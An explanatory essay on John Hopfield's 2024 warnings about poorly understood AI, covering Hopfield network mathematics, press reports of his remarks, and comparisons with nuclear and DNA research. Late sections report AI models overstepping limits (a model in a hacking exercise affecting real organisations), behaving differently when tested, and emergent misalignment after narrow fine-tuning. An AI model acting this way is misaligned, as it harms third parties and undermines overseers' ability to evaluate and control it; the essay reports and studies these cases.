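# John Hopfield's warnings about poorly understood AI after the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

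## Who is John Hopfield, and what was the Nobel Prize for?

John Hopfield, born in Chicago in 1933, is an American theoretical physicist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The prize honoured their work on artificial neural networks, which are computing systems built from many simple connected units and loosely modelled on the brain. These networks underlie most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 October 2024, the day the prize was announced, Hopfield told a press conference at Princeton University that he was unnerved by AI systems whose inner workings and limits nobody understands. His own best-known network, published in 1982, is well understood because its behaviour follows from a few lines of algebra.

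Hopfield came to neural networks in mid-career. He took his doctorate at Cornell in 1958 and made his name in solid-state physics, where he showed that light passing through a crystal mixes with the crystal's electronic excitations to form a hybrid he called the polariton. Around 1970 he turned to biological molecules, studying how haemoglobin binds oxygen, how electrons hop between proteins and, in a 1974 paper, how cells copy genetic information with so few mistakes. The Princeton physicist William Bialek writes in *Moving boundaries* (2024) that the chemical fit between matching DNA bases explains an error rate of about one in 10,000, but cells achieve about one in 100 million. Hopfield proposed that cells use energy for a further round of checking, which he named kinetic proofreading. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view* (2025), he credits the 1974 paper with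 turning his attention from the structure of molecules to the function of whole networks of reactions. By 1980 he wanted to model the nervous system on computers that Princeton did not have, according to Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), and he moved to the California Institute of Technology. He published the neural network paper two years later.

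*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) opens with the observation that sound waves need atoms that collide, but almost any reasonable force between the atoms will produce them, so the details of the force do not matter much. Hopfield asked whether memory might likewise be an emergent property, meaning a property of a large system that one cannot readily foresee from its individual parts. He was not the first to connect simplified neurons into a network, or even to compare such a network to a magnet. Shun-ichi Amari, Kaoru Nakano and William Little had all published related models in the 1970s. But AI researchers had largely abandoned neural networks by then, as Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts, and Hopfield's paper brought people back, many of them physicists.

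The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) that the two men had used ideas from physics to lay the groundwork for today's machine learning, in which computers learn from examples. The equations below come almost unchanged from the theory of magnets, though some physicists complained that the work was not physics.

### How a Hopfield network works

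A Hopfield network stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern from a damaged part. It has N units, each in one of two states, +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of N such values, such as the black and white pixels of a small picture. Hopfield's paper mostly uses 0 and 1, but he noted that using ±1 is equivalent to choosing better thresholds and doubles the storage at a given accuracy.

Every pair of units has a connection, and every connection has a weight. To store a set of patterns, one sets the weight between unit i and unit j to

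w_ij = Σ x_i x_j, summed over the stored patterns, with w_ii = 0,

where x_i is the value of unit i in a given pattern. Each pattern in which the two units agree adds 1 to the weight between them, and each pattern in which they disagree subtracts 1. The weight is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a connection between two brain cells strengthens when they are repeatedly active together, and this is a simple version of his idea. There is no trial and error in it. One pass of arithmetic fixes all the weights.

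For recall, one puts the network into a starting state, say a stored picture with some pixels wrong, and then updates the units one at a time in random order. Updating unit i means adding up its input from all the others,

h_i = Σ w_ij s_j,

where s_j is the present state of unit j. If the input is positive, the unit goes to +1; if negative, to −1; if zero, it stays as it was. This continues until no unit changes any more.

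That it ever stops is not obvious, since each change alters the input to every other unit. Hopfield's proof uses an energy function, a number computed from the state of the whole network:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

summed over all i and j (the ½ is there because each pair turns up twice). The energy is low when units joined by positive weights agree and units joined by negative weights differ. Suppose unit i changes from s_i to s_i′. Only the terms containing unit i are affected, and because the weights are symmetric they combine into

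ΔE = −(s_i′ − s_i) h_i.

If the unit moved up to +1, the bracket is +2 and the input was positive, so E fell. If it moved down to −1, the bracket is −2 and the input was negative, so E also fell. If the unit didn't change, E didn't either. The energy therefore never rises, and since the network has only finitely many states, it must eventually settle in one where no single update would lower the energy. People usually picture this as a landscape with valleys, in which the network rolls downhill from wherever it starts.

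The same formula gives the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, so that many arrangements are stable. Physicists studying such materials start from the forces and look for the stable arrangements. The physicist Haim Sompolinsky explains in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) that Hopfield did the reverse, starting with the stable arrangements he wanted and working out forces that would produce them.

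### A network of four units

For example, a network of four units can store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The rule gives a weight of +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and a weight of −1 between every other pair. When the network is in the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, so E = −6.

Now damage the pattern by flipping the first unit, which gives (−1, +1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 now contribute +1 each and the remaining three still contribute −1, so E = 0. The input to unit 1 is

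(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3.

This is positive, so the unit flips to +1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −6. If another unit had been chosen at random first, nothing would have changed, because the inputs to units 2, 3 and 4 are +1, −1 and −1, which match their current states.

The reversed pattern, (−1, −1, +1, +1), is also stable. The energy depends only on products of two states, and flipping every unit leaves those products unchanged, so its energy is also −6. The input to unit 1 is now −3, which holds it at −1, and the other units are held in place in the same way. This is the simplest example of a spurious state, a stable pattern that nobody stored.

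Four units have only sixteen possible states, so one can write down what happens to every one of them.

| Units matching the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −6 | It is already in the stored pattern |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | The stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | The stored or the reversed pattern, depending on which unit updates first |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The reversed pattern |
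| 0 | 1 | −6 | It is already in the reversed pattern |

The six states at the top of the landscape also show why the units have to update one at a time. If all four updated at once from (−1, −1, −1, −1), they would all flip to +1, then all flip back at the next step, and keep alternating forever.

### Spurious states and the storage limit

When the same weights store several patterns, the spurious states include blends as well as reversals. In one such blend, each unit takes the value it has in the majority of three stored patterns. Hopfield encountered spurious states at once when he stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and let it run from random starting points. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its reversal, 5% ended very close to one, and the other 10% settled in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Marco Baiesi and Samir Suweis point out in *The enduring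 relevance of simple machine learning models* (Europhysics News, 2025) that spurious states become more likely as more patterns are stored.

A rough calculation shows why the network can also store only a limited number of patterns. Suppose it is in one of p stored patterns. That pattern contributes a signal of N − 1 to each unit's input, always pushing the unit toward its correct value. The other p − 1 patterns contribute +1s and −1s that mostly cancel if the patterns are random, leaving noise of typical size √((N − 1)(p − 1)). With 100 units and five patterns, the signal is 99 and the noise is about 20, so errors are rare. With fifty patterns, the noise is about 70, so some units will flip to the wrong value and cause errors in others.

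From this kind of reasoning and from simulations with 30 and 100 units, Hopfield estimated that a network can hold about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors in recall become severe. At that load, with 15 patterns in 100 units, about half the patterns came back with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest drifted to something quite different. Three years later, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from spin-glass theory to calculate a limit of 0.138 for very large networks. The two figures are close but not quite comparable, because Hopfield's came from small networks of 0s and 1s. At the 1985 limit, a network of 1,000 units can hold roughly 138 patterns if up to 1.5% of the units can be wrong on recall. Perfect recall lowers the limit to N/(2 ln N) patterns for N units, or about 72 patterns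 for the same network.

Amit and colleagues found that at the limit, the stable states close to the stored patterns disappear all at once. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), a longer paper by the same three physicists, reports that simulations past the limit still showed a faint resemblance to the stored patterns, but with too many errors for meaningful recall. Overload also ruins all the stored patterns, not just the latest, unless the network has some way to forget. Hopfield suggested capping each weight at ±3, so that old patterns are gradually lost as new ones are added.

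They also found that above about 0.05 patterns per unit, well within the range where recall works, the network's lowest-energy states resemble none of the stored patterns. The stored patterns remain only as shallower valleys in the energy landscape. A network can therefore pass every test of recall even though its deepest valleys are states that nobody chose to store.

### From the Hopfield network to today's models

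Between 1983 and 1985, Hinton and his collaborators, including Hopfield's former doctoral student Terrence Sejnowski, developed the Hopfield network into the Boltzmann machine. They made the updates partly random, so the network sometimes moves to a higher-energy state and, in the long run, visits each state with a probability that depends on its energy. They also added hidden units, which do not correspond to any part of the data, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights until the network generates patterns that resemble its training examples.

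The Boltzmann machine learned too slowly to be of much use, and today's networks descend mainly from a different design, the feedforward network. Its signals run one way, from input through layers of hidden units to output, whereas in a Hopfield network every unit acts on every other. Engineers train feedforward networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 what this method could do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes how the two approaches were combined in the 2000s. Hinton and his colleagues used a simplified Boltzmann machine to find good starting weights for feedforward networks with many layers, then trained the networks further with backpropagation.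 Within a few years faster processors had made the Boltzmann step unnecessary, but by then its results had persuaded people that deep networks were worth training.

Hopfield networks therefore influenced modern AI, but indirectly. Princeton University overstated their role when it described them in its announcement as a foundation of "all modern artificial intelligence". Bialek says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are "very far from the Hopfield model" and might have come about without it, although it was in fact part of the history that led to them. Hopfield's later work has a closer connection to language models. In 2016 he and Dmitry Krotov changed the energy function so that a network could store vastly more patterns. Other researchers later found a mathematical connection between these newer networks and the transformer, the design language models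 are based on, but the transformer already existed by then.

For Hopfield's warnings, the difference that matters most is in how much people can work out about each kind of system. It would be wrong to say that a Hopfield network has readable parts. Each weight is a sum over all the stored patterns, and no unit holds any one of them. But whoever builds the network knows the formula that set the weights and knows a quantity that every update lowers or leaves alone, and from these a physicist with pencil and paper can work out how many patterns will fit, how many errors to expect and where recall will collapse. (It took a good physicist: the calculation of the limit is hard going.)

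Nobody can do this for a large trained model. Its weights, which now often number in the hundreds of billions, come from a long series of small corrections rather than from a written formula, and nobody has an energy function whose valleys would correspond to what the model will do. Bialek says it is nearly impossible to point to one unit in such a network and say what it does. Baiesi and Suweis, in Europhysics News, contrast the simple early models with "black-box" systems whose decisions are often inscrutable. Hopfield told Physics Today in late 2024 that no horde of people was working on the biggest of these questions, "because nobody knows where to start".

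## What exactly did Hopfield say about AI, and when?

Hopfield warned publicly about AI in March 2023, a year and a half before the prize, by signing an open letter for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He had explained earlier why nobody can be sure what a neural network will do, but he did not call it a danger then.

### An interview without a warning

Hopfield gave the explanation in a conversation with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, which the Artificial Intelligence podcast (2020) released on 29 February 2020. They probably recorded it some months earlier, since Hopfield mentions Jim Peebles, a 2019 physics laureate, as one of that year's winners. In the transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Hopfield*, he says that one can rely on a network "pretty well" when a new question resembles the examples it learned from. If the question comes from outside those examples,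 "you have no way of knowing how the system is going to behave". He gave the example of a ball rolling across a street at dusk. Unlike a person, a network that was never trained on such a scene does not expect a child to come running after the ball.

Hopfield also told Fridman that his own network was unusual. He said it is very difficult to work out what most systems that run on an outside supply of energy will do, and he agreed with Fridman that you have to run them to see. The exceptions are systems with something like an energy function, which he thought most systems probably lacked.

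Hopfield admitted that he had never been able to explain very well what he meant by understanding, but he gave an example. A big enough machine could simulate the weather accurately by following every molecule in the air, but this would be "no good for understanding". To understand the weather, one needs wind patterns, hurricanes and differences in pressure. So when Hopfield later called for AI to be understood, he presumably wanted a true description of a network that is shorter than the complete list engineers already have of what every unit does.

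Hopfield gives no warning about AI in this conversation, which lasts over an hour. He expected AI to advance in fits and starts, with researchers taking a simple model of the brain as far as it would go, until it "sort of grinds into the sand", and then borrowing another idea from neurobiology. He did not know how many such rounds it would take to make something like a human, though he went along with Fridman's suggestion that it might be a couple more. This was the closest he came to a forecast, and he did not say how many years it would take.

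### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks that could destroy humanity, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. The letter also describes a race to build AI systems that "not even their creators" can understand or dependably control, which is very close to what Hopfield would say at Princeton.

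EMSNow's reprint of the letter, *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, lists Hopfield among the early signatories as a professor emeritus at Princeton and the "inventor of associative neural networks". In a story that Newsday (2024) carried on the day of the prize, the Associated Press (AP) wrote that he had signed "early petitions" calling for strong control of the technology, but did not name them.

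Hopfield's signature is poor evidence of how much of the letter he agreed with. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them among the letter's first signatories. They heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Hardly any had signed hoping for an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Hopfield may have supported the letter more fully than Vardi did, but we can't treat its demands as his own proposals.

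### The press conference of 8 October 2024

Hopfield, who was 91, joined Princeton's celebration of the prize by video from a cottage in the English village of Selborne, where he was staying with his wife. About 350 people attended in a campus auditorium. The university's vice president for communications asked him some of the questions that reporters had sent in beforehand. According to Tomlinson (2024), in *John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics for Work on Artificial Neural Networks* (Princeton Alumni Weekly), Hopfield spoke at length about AI in response to a question that invited him to discuss its spread and noted that Hinton had been outspoken about its dangers.

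The fullest quotations come from the news agency AFP, whose story CGTN ran as *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create*. Hopfield said that people are used to technologies that "have capabilities in both directions", good and bad. But as a physicist he was "very unnerved by something which has no control" and which he did not understand well enough to know how far one could drive it. He said that modern AI systems seemed to be "absolute marvels", but that the lack of understanding of how they function was "very, very unnerving". For this reason he, and he thought Hinton too, "would strongly advocate understanding as an essential need of the field". He expected the field to develop abilities beyond what people can now imagine.

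AFP's opening sentence has Hopfield finding "recent advances in the technology" very unnerving and warning of a possible catastrophe, whereas in the fuller account further down, he calls it unnerving that people don't understand the systems. The word "catastrophe" is the agency's. It is a fair enough summary, because Hopfield went on to mention ice-nine, the invented substance that freezes the world's oceans by accident in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, and the chance that some unwanted behaviour might lie hidden in a system with many interacting parts. But he offered these as things nobody can rule out, and none of the quoted sentences calls a disaster likely.

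Hopfield raised a second worry in the same answer, most of which the AFP story left out. Tomlinson quotes him as "worried about a world of control" and reports that he brought up George Orwell's *1984* along with Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*. Hopfield seems to have feared both that technology would escape its makers' control, as an invention does in *Cat's Cradle*, and that it would be used to control people, as the government does in *1984*. The short reports don't show how he connected these fears.

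### "Run you" or "outrun you"?

Hopfield said that afternoon that he worried about anything that says it is faster and bigger than you are and then asks whether you can "peacefully inhabit" with it, by which he presumably meant live alongside it. The remark was reported in three versions, which differ in what comes between the claim about speed and size and the question.

| Report | Before the question about living together | After it |
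|---|---|---|
| CGTN, from AFP | Faster and bigger, then an ellipsis | "I don't know, I worry." |
| Tomlinson | Faster and bigger, "and I can also run you" | "I don't know. I worry." |
| Caltech | Big, fast, bigger and faster, "and I can also outrun you" | "I don't know." |

If Hopfield said "outrun", he was repeating himself, since he had just said "faster". If he said "run", he was imagining a machine that manages people's affairs for them, which is close to what researchers call loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. "Run you" is the likelier reading because it adds something to the sentence and fits better with the "world of control" and with Orwell. But this is still a guess about one syllable heard over a video link, so anyone who wants to quote Hopfield as having warned that AI might rule over people should check the recording first.

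In all three versions, this is the only place where he spoke of the technology as though it had a will of its own. In the rest of the answer, as AFP quotes it, people direct the technology, and the problem is that they don't know its limits.

### What did he compare AI with?

Many accounts of the press conference include a comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In the AFP report, Hopfield says that he has watched the rise of two powerful but potentially hazardous technologies in his lifetime, biological engineering and nuclear physics. AP's version in Newsday has work on viruses and nuclear energy, which can both help and harm society. Princeton University leaves out the nuclear half altogether. In its account, Hopfield said that AI is now where gene editing was a few decades ago, when he and other scientists helped to draw ethical guardrails around it. (Given the dates, he was probably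 talking about recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms in the laboratory, which biologists debated in the 1970s.)

All three comparisons are paraphrases that don't put the names of the technologies in quotation marks, so Hopfield's exact words for them remain uncertain. AP also spoke to Hopfield directly that day, and its story gives the comparison before it turns to the press conference. Its mention of viruses may therefore come from that separate conversation, which would explain why it appears nowhere else.

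None of the three reports has Hopfield comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He did discuss nuclear weapons later that month in an interview about his education, The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Nobel Laureate John Hopfield ’54 H’92 on Role of Liberal Arts Foundation* (2024), but AI did not come up. He explained that he had avoided "the physics of the small" as a student in the early 1950s because he feared it would lead him into weapons work. He added that people now understand the physics of these weapons and that the issue has become much more political. By contrast, his complaint about AI was that nobody understands it.

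AFP's "gathering" at Princeton and AP's "news conference" were the same event, though the different descriptions make it easy to count Hopfield's remarks twice. The date and the reference to *Cat's Cradle* match in both reports. Princeton held another celebration on 11 October, which Hopfield attended in person. The university's account of it reports that he thanked everybody for coming and does not mention AI risk.

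### The telephone interview

Hopfield made a second statement on 8 October, when Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize organisation telephoned him in Selborne for Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024). Skuse (2024) quotes the part about AI in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*. "I share his worries," Hopfield said of Hinton. He added that one always worries when things look very powerful and one doesn't understand why, which means that "you don't understand how to control them, or if control is an issue".

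Hinton had told Smith that people urgently need to work on how to keep control of AI. Hopfield agreed that there was reason to worry, but his last few words left open whether control is a problem at all. He claimed that without knowing why a system is powerful, one can't say what it might do or whether anybody needs to restrain it. This claim is weaker than a prediction that AI will escape human control, and harder to refute.

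### After October 2024

Hopfield did not campaign on the warning. Student journalists from Princeton, Cornell and Swarthmore interviewed him jointly that autumn, and in The Daily Princetonian's *Q&A with 2024 Nobel Laureate, Professor Emeritus John Hopfield* (2024) he discusses his parents, his teachers and his move into biology. On machine learning he gave careers advice, saying the subject is "not broad enough to take seriously as an undergraduate major". At the end of the year he complained to Physics Today that nobody knows where to start on the biggest questions about large networks, but he was talking about the state of the science, not danger.

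The slides for Hopfield's Nobel lecture, given at Stockholm University on 8 December 2024, don't mention risk either. The eleven slides are mostly portraits of teachers and colleagues with a line or two of text, so he could have mentioned it aloud. On the last slide, he calls the way mind emerges from brain "the deepest question posed by our humanity".

In a video interview after the prize, summarised by TubeGraph, the interviewer asked Hopfield to predict the next decade of neural networks. He replied that the future is uncertain until it becomes clear which kind of model will dominate. He feared that engineering efficiency would crowd out science in a broader sense, which he thought would be a mistake. This was a milder version of what he had said at Princeton, where he also valued knowing how a thing works over getting it to work.

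After the few sentences of October 2024, Smith recorded a longer conversation with Hopfield at the cottage, which the Nobel organisation released on 9 July 2025. According to the publisher's description of the episode, *John Hopfield* (Nobel Prize Conversations, 2025), they discuss the future of AI and Hopfield's "greatest fears about it". The description gives no details of those fears.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, among the signers, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* adds the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Hopfield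 is not among these names, but the statement has more than 130,000 signatures, so he may still have signed it. It is also unconfirmed whether he signed the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The pause letter is the only one of the institute's public statements that he is confirmed to have signed.

Hopfield did not give a probability of disaster in these quoted remarks, or a date for any of the abilities he expected AI to develop. He proposed no law, licensing scheme or limit on model size, and the only detailed measures attached to his name are those that other people wrote into the 2023 letter. He recommended that the field come to understand what it is building, but did not say who should do this work or whether development should wait for it.

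## Does lack of understanding make AI dangerous in the way Hopfield argued?

Hopfield's argument gives good reason to think that AI systems may hold harmful surprises, but it does not show that such surprises are likely. Much depends on whether testing can take the place of understanding, as it does for many drugs. He never set the argument out formally. Pieced together from his remarks at Princeton, it runs roughly like this:

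1. Large systems of interacting parts have emergent properties, which nobody can foresee from the parts alone.
2. Modern AI models are systems of this kind.
3. So a powerful model may have unwanted properties that its makers know nothing about.
4. Makers who don't know a model's properties don't know the limits of what it can do, or whether they can control it.
5. So understanding must come first.

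The last step goes a little beyond what Hopfield said. He called understanding essential, which is compatible with building and studying the systems at the same time.

### More is different

In *PU's John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics*, Gilpin quotes Hopfield as saying that sufficiently large and complex systems can have properties "which you can't possibly intuit" from their elementary particles. "You have to say the system contains some new physics," he added. He presumably meant these properties, not a new force of nature. Physicists of his generation knew this distinction from an essay by Philip Anderson, a theorist of solids at Bell Laboratories.

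Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that everything obeys a few fundamental laws but denied that knowing them enables anyone to "reconstruct the universe" from them. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule of twice the weight does this a tenth as often, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does it. The same laws govern all three, but a chemist who studies sugar has to ignore the flipping and treat the molecules as left-handed or right-handed. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, after they had all the laws they needed.

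Hopfield worked among people who thought this way. Bialek notes that Hopfield spoke about haemoglobin at a 1973 Nobel symposium on collective phenomena, where Anderson gave the summary and stressed that the physics of life belonged to the subject.

But Anderson's essay supports pessimism less than one might expect. He thought that predicting a complex whole from its parts was nearly impossible, but that taking the whole apart could be very fruitful. Once physicists understood superconductivity, Brian Josephson could use the theory to predict an effect that nobody had seen. Bialek calls the Hopfield network's recall of memories emergent in the same sense as magnetism, yet physicists calculated where that recall fails. So emergence doesn't make a system impossible to understand, but the research may take decades, and companies are releasing AI models much faster than that.

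### Something hidden in the works

Hopfield then argued that unforeseen effects could also be unwanted. According to CGTN, he said nobody knows whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". His example was ice-nine from *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature. A scientist invents it to help soldiers cross mud, but it turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine. When some of it falls into the sea, all the oceans freeze.

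Ice-nine is a good illustration of emergence, because nobody could tell from a single water molecule that the molecules could lock together in this other way. It also illustrates an irreversible mistake well. But it is a poor illustration of ignorance, because the characters who carry ice-nine around know exactly what it does and destroy the world through carelessness.

Spurious states, the stable patterns that nobody stored in Hopfield's network, are a closer model of the worry, though Hopfield did not use them as one. A network of four units has sixteen states, which can be checked by hand. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰, too many to find the spurious ones by checking every state. However, a spurious state is usually just a muddled memory. A hidden property is dangerous only if the system can also do harm, and Hopfield said little about how that would happen.

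In a modern model, Jan Betley and colleagues found something closer to what Hopfield feared. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class. This is one experiment on a deliberately altered model, but it shows that narrow training can produce a broad, unwanted change that the training examples don't contain.

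### The nuclear comparison

Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, also had to consider whether they might destroy the world by accident. If a bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures.

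Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a report dated 1946. It compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air's electrons radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Teller and his colleagues didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they made the most dangerous assumptions they could, for instance that nuclei react whenever they collide. The loss was still larger than the gain at every temperature, though only about 1.6 times as large at the worst point. The abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that reaching such temperatures would take bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned.

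That report came a year after the first bomb test, so it can't have reassured the physicists beforehand. But Konopinski had done earlier calculations, and Bethe told the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. The 1946 report was more cautious, concluding that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread but calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

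The physicists could do their calculation without fully understanding how air burns, because every possible fire must obey limits on energy and they could assume the worst values for the numbers they didn't know. The energy function serves a similar purpose for a Hopfield network, but nobody has one for a large AI model, so nobody can do the equivalent calculation. In this respect, AI is in a worse position than the bomb was. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientists in many countries knew in advance how much the bomb might matter. They also knew what it was supposed to do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it.

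Even a good theory can give a wrong prediction if one assumption is wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 that scientists predicted would yield 6 to 7 megatons but that yielded 15. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would not react. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

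### The DNA comparison

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA in the 1970s had no such theory. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", which also fairly describes Hopfield's worry about AI.

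Scientists observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the recombinant DNA work could resume under safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the safeguards into guidelines in 1976. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, remembered the meeting as "both exciting and confusing".

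The guidelines required experiments suspected of being more dangerous to use more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. For the highest grade of precautions, researchers had to check the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Politicians proposed laws, but none passed. The guidelines worked anyway, partly because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. NIH scientists also tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the DNA in this form far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency began relaxing the rules in 1978.

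Princeton University does not name the group in which Hopfield helped draw up guardrails. He may have helped with the national rules, or he could equally have sat on one of the biohazards committees that the 1976 guidelines required each institution to have.

This history fits his argument better than the bomb does. The biologists could not calculate the danger, so they slowed down and learned more before they loosened the rules. They did not wait for a complete theory, which supports the weaker reading of his last step. But they had advantages that AI developers lack, because they could weaken a bacterium and keep it in a sealed room, while AI companies sell their models to the public. Most of the biologists also depended on one public agency for money, and no agency has similar power over AI companies. Berg said in 1977, as Distillations magazine recounts, that the pause had been right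 "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

### Can testing replace understanding?

People safely use many things they do not understand. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and general anaesthesia still has no complete explanation. Doctors learned from trials and long experience which doses help and which harm. If that kind of evidence is enough for medicine, AI may not need a theory either.

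One answer is statistical. If a fault never appears in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of uses. After 10,000 trials without a fault, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 faults in a billion uses. That rate is acceptable for wrong answers to trivia questions, but some kinds of fault are too serious to happen even once.

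The sum also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative without proper tests of its effects in pregnancy, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects, many with malformed limbs. Neural networks can likewise fail on unfamiliar questions, as Hopfield noted in 2020. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a drug acts the same way inside and outside a trial. The AI company Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

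Testing an AI model can itself do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the British government's AI Security Institute had the model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The test revealed this behaviour, which counts in favour of testing, but only after outsiders had been affected.

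Biologists handle the same problem by asking how far a mistake could spread. In Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026), the geneticist Craig Venter says we know less than 1% about how all our genes function and that he has seen little progress in twenty years. Doctors nevertheless treat sickle cell anaemia with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing it, explains that such a treatment puts only the patient at risk. She objects to editing embryos at present because the changes would pass to future generations and nobody can guarantee they are safe.

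Hopfield's argument would be stronger if it distinguished between AI systems by what they can do. He treats lack of understanding as unnerving in general, but it matters much less for a program that sorts photographs than for one that can act on its own across the internet. Testing is a reasonable substitute for understanding when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, but mistakes by the systems that worried him most may be large, hidden and irreversible.

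### Are the jumps in ability real?

Some researchers doubt that AI is as unpredictable as it looks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

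Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and the answer earns credit only if all ten digits are right. The expected score is p¹⁰, so as p improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When answers could earn partial credit, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly.

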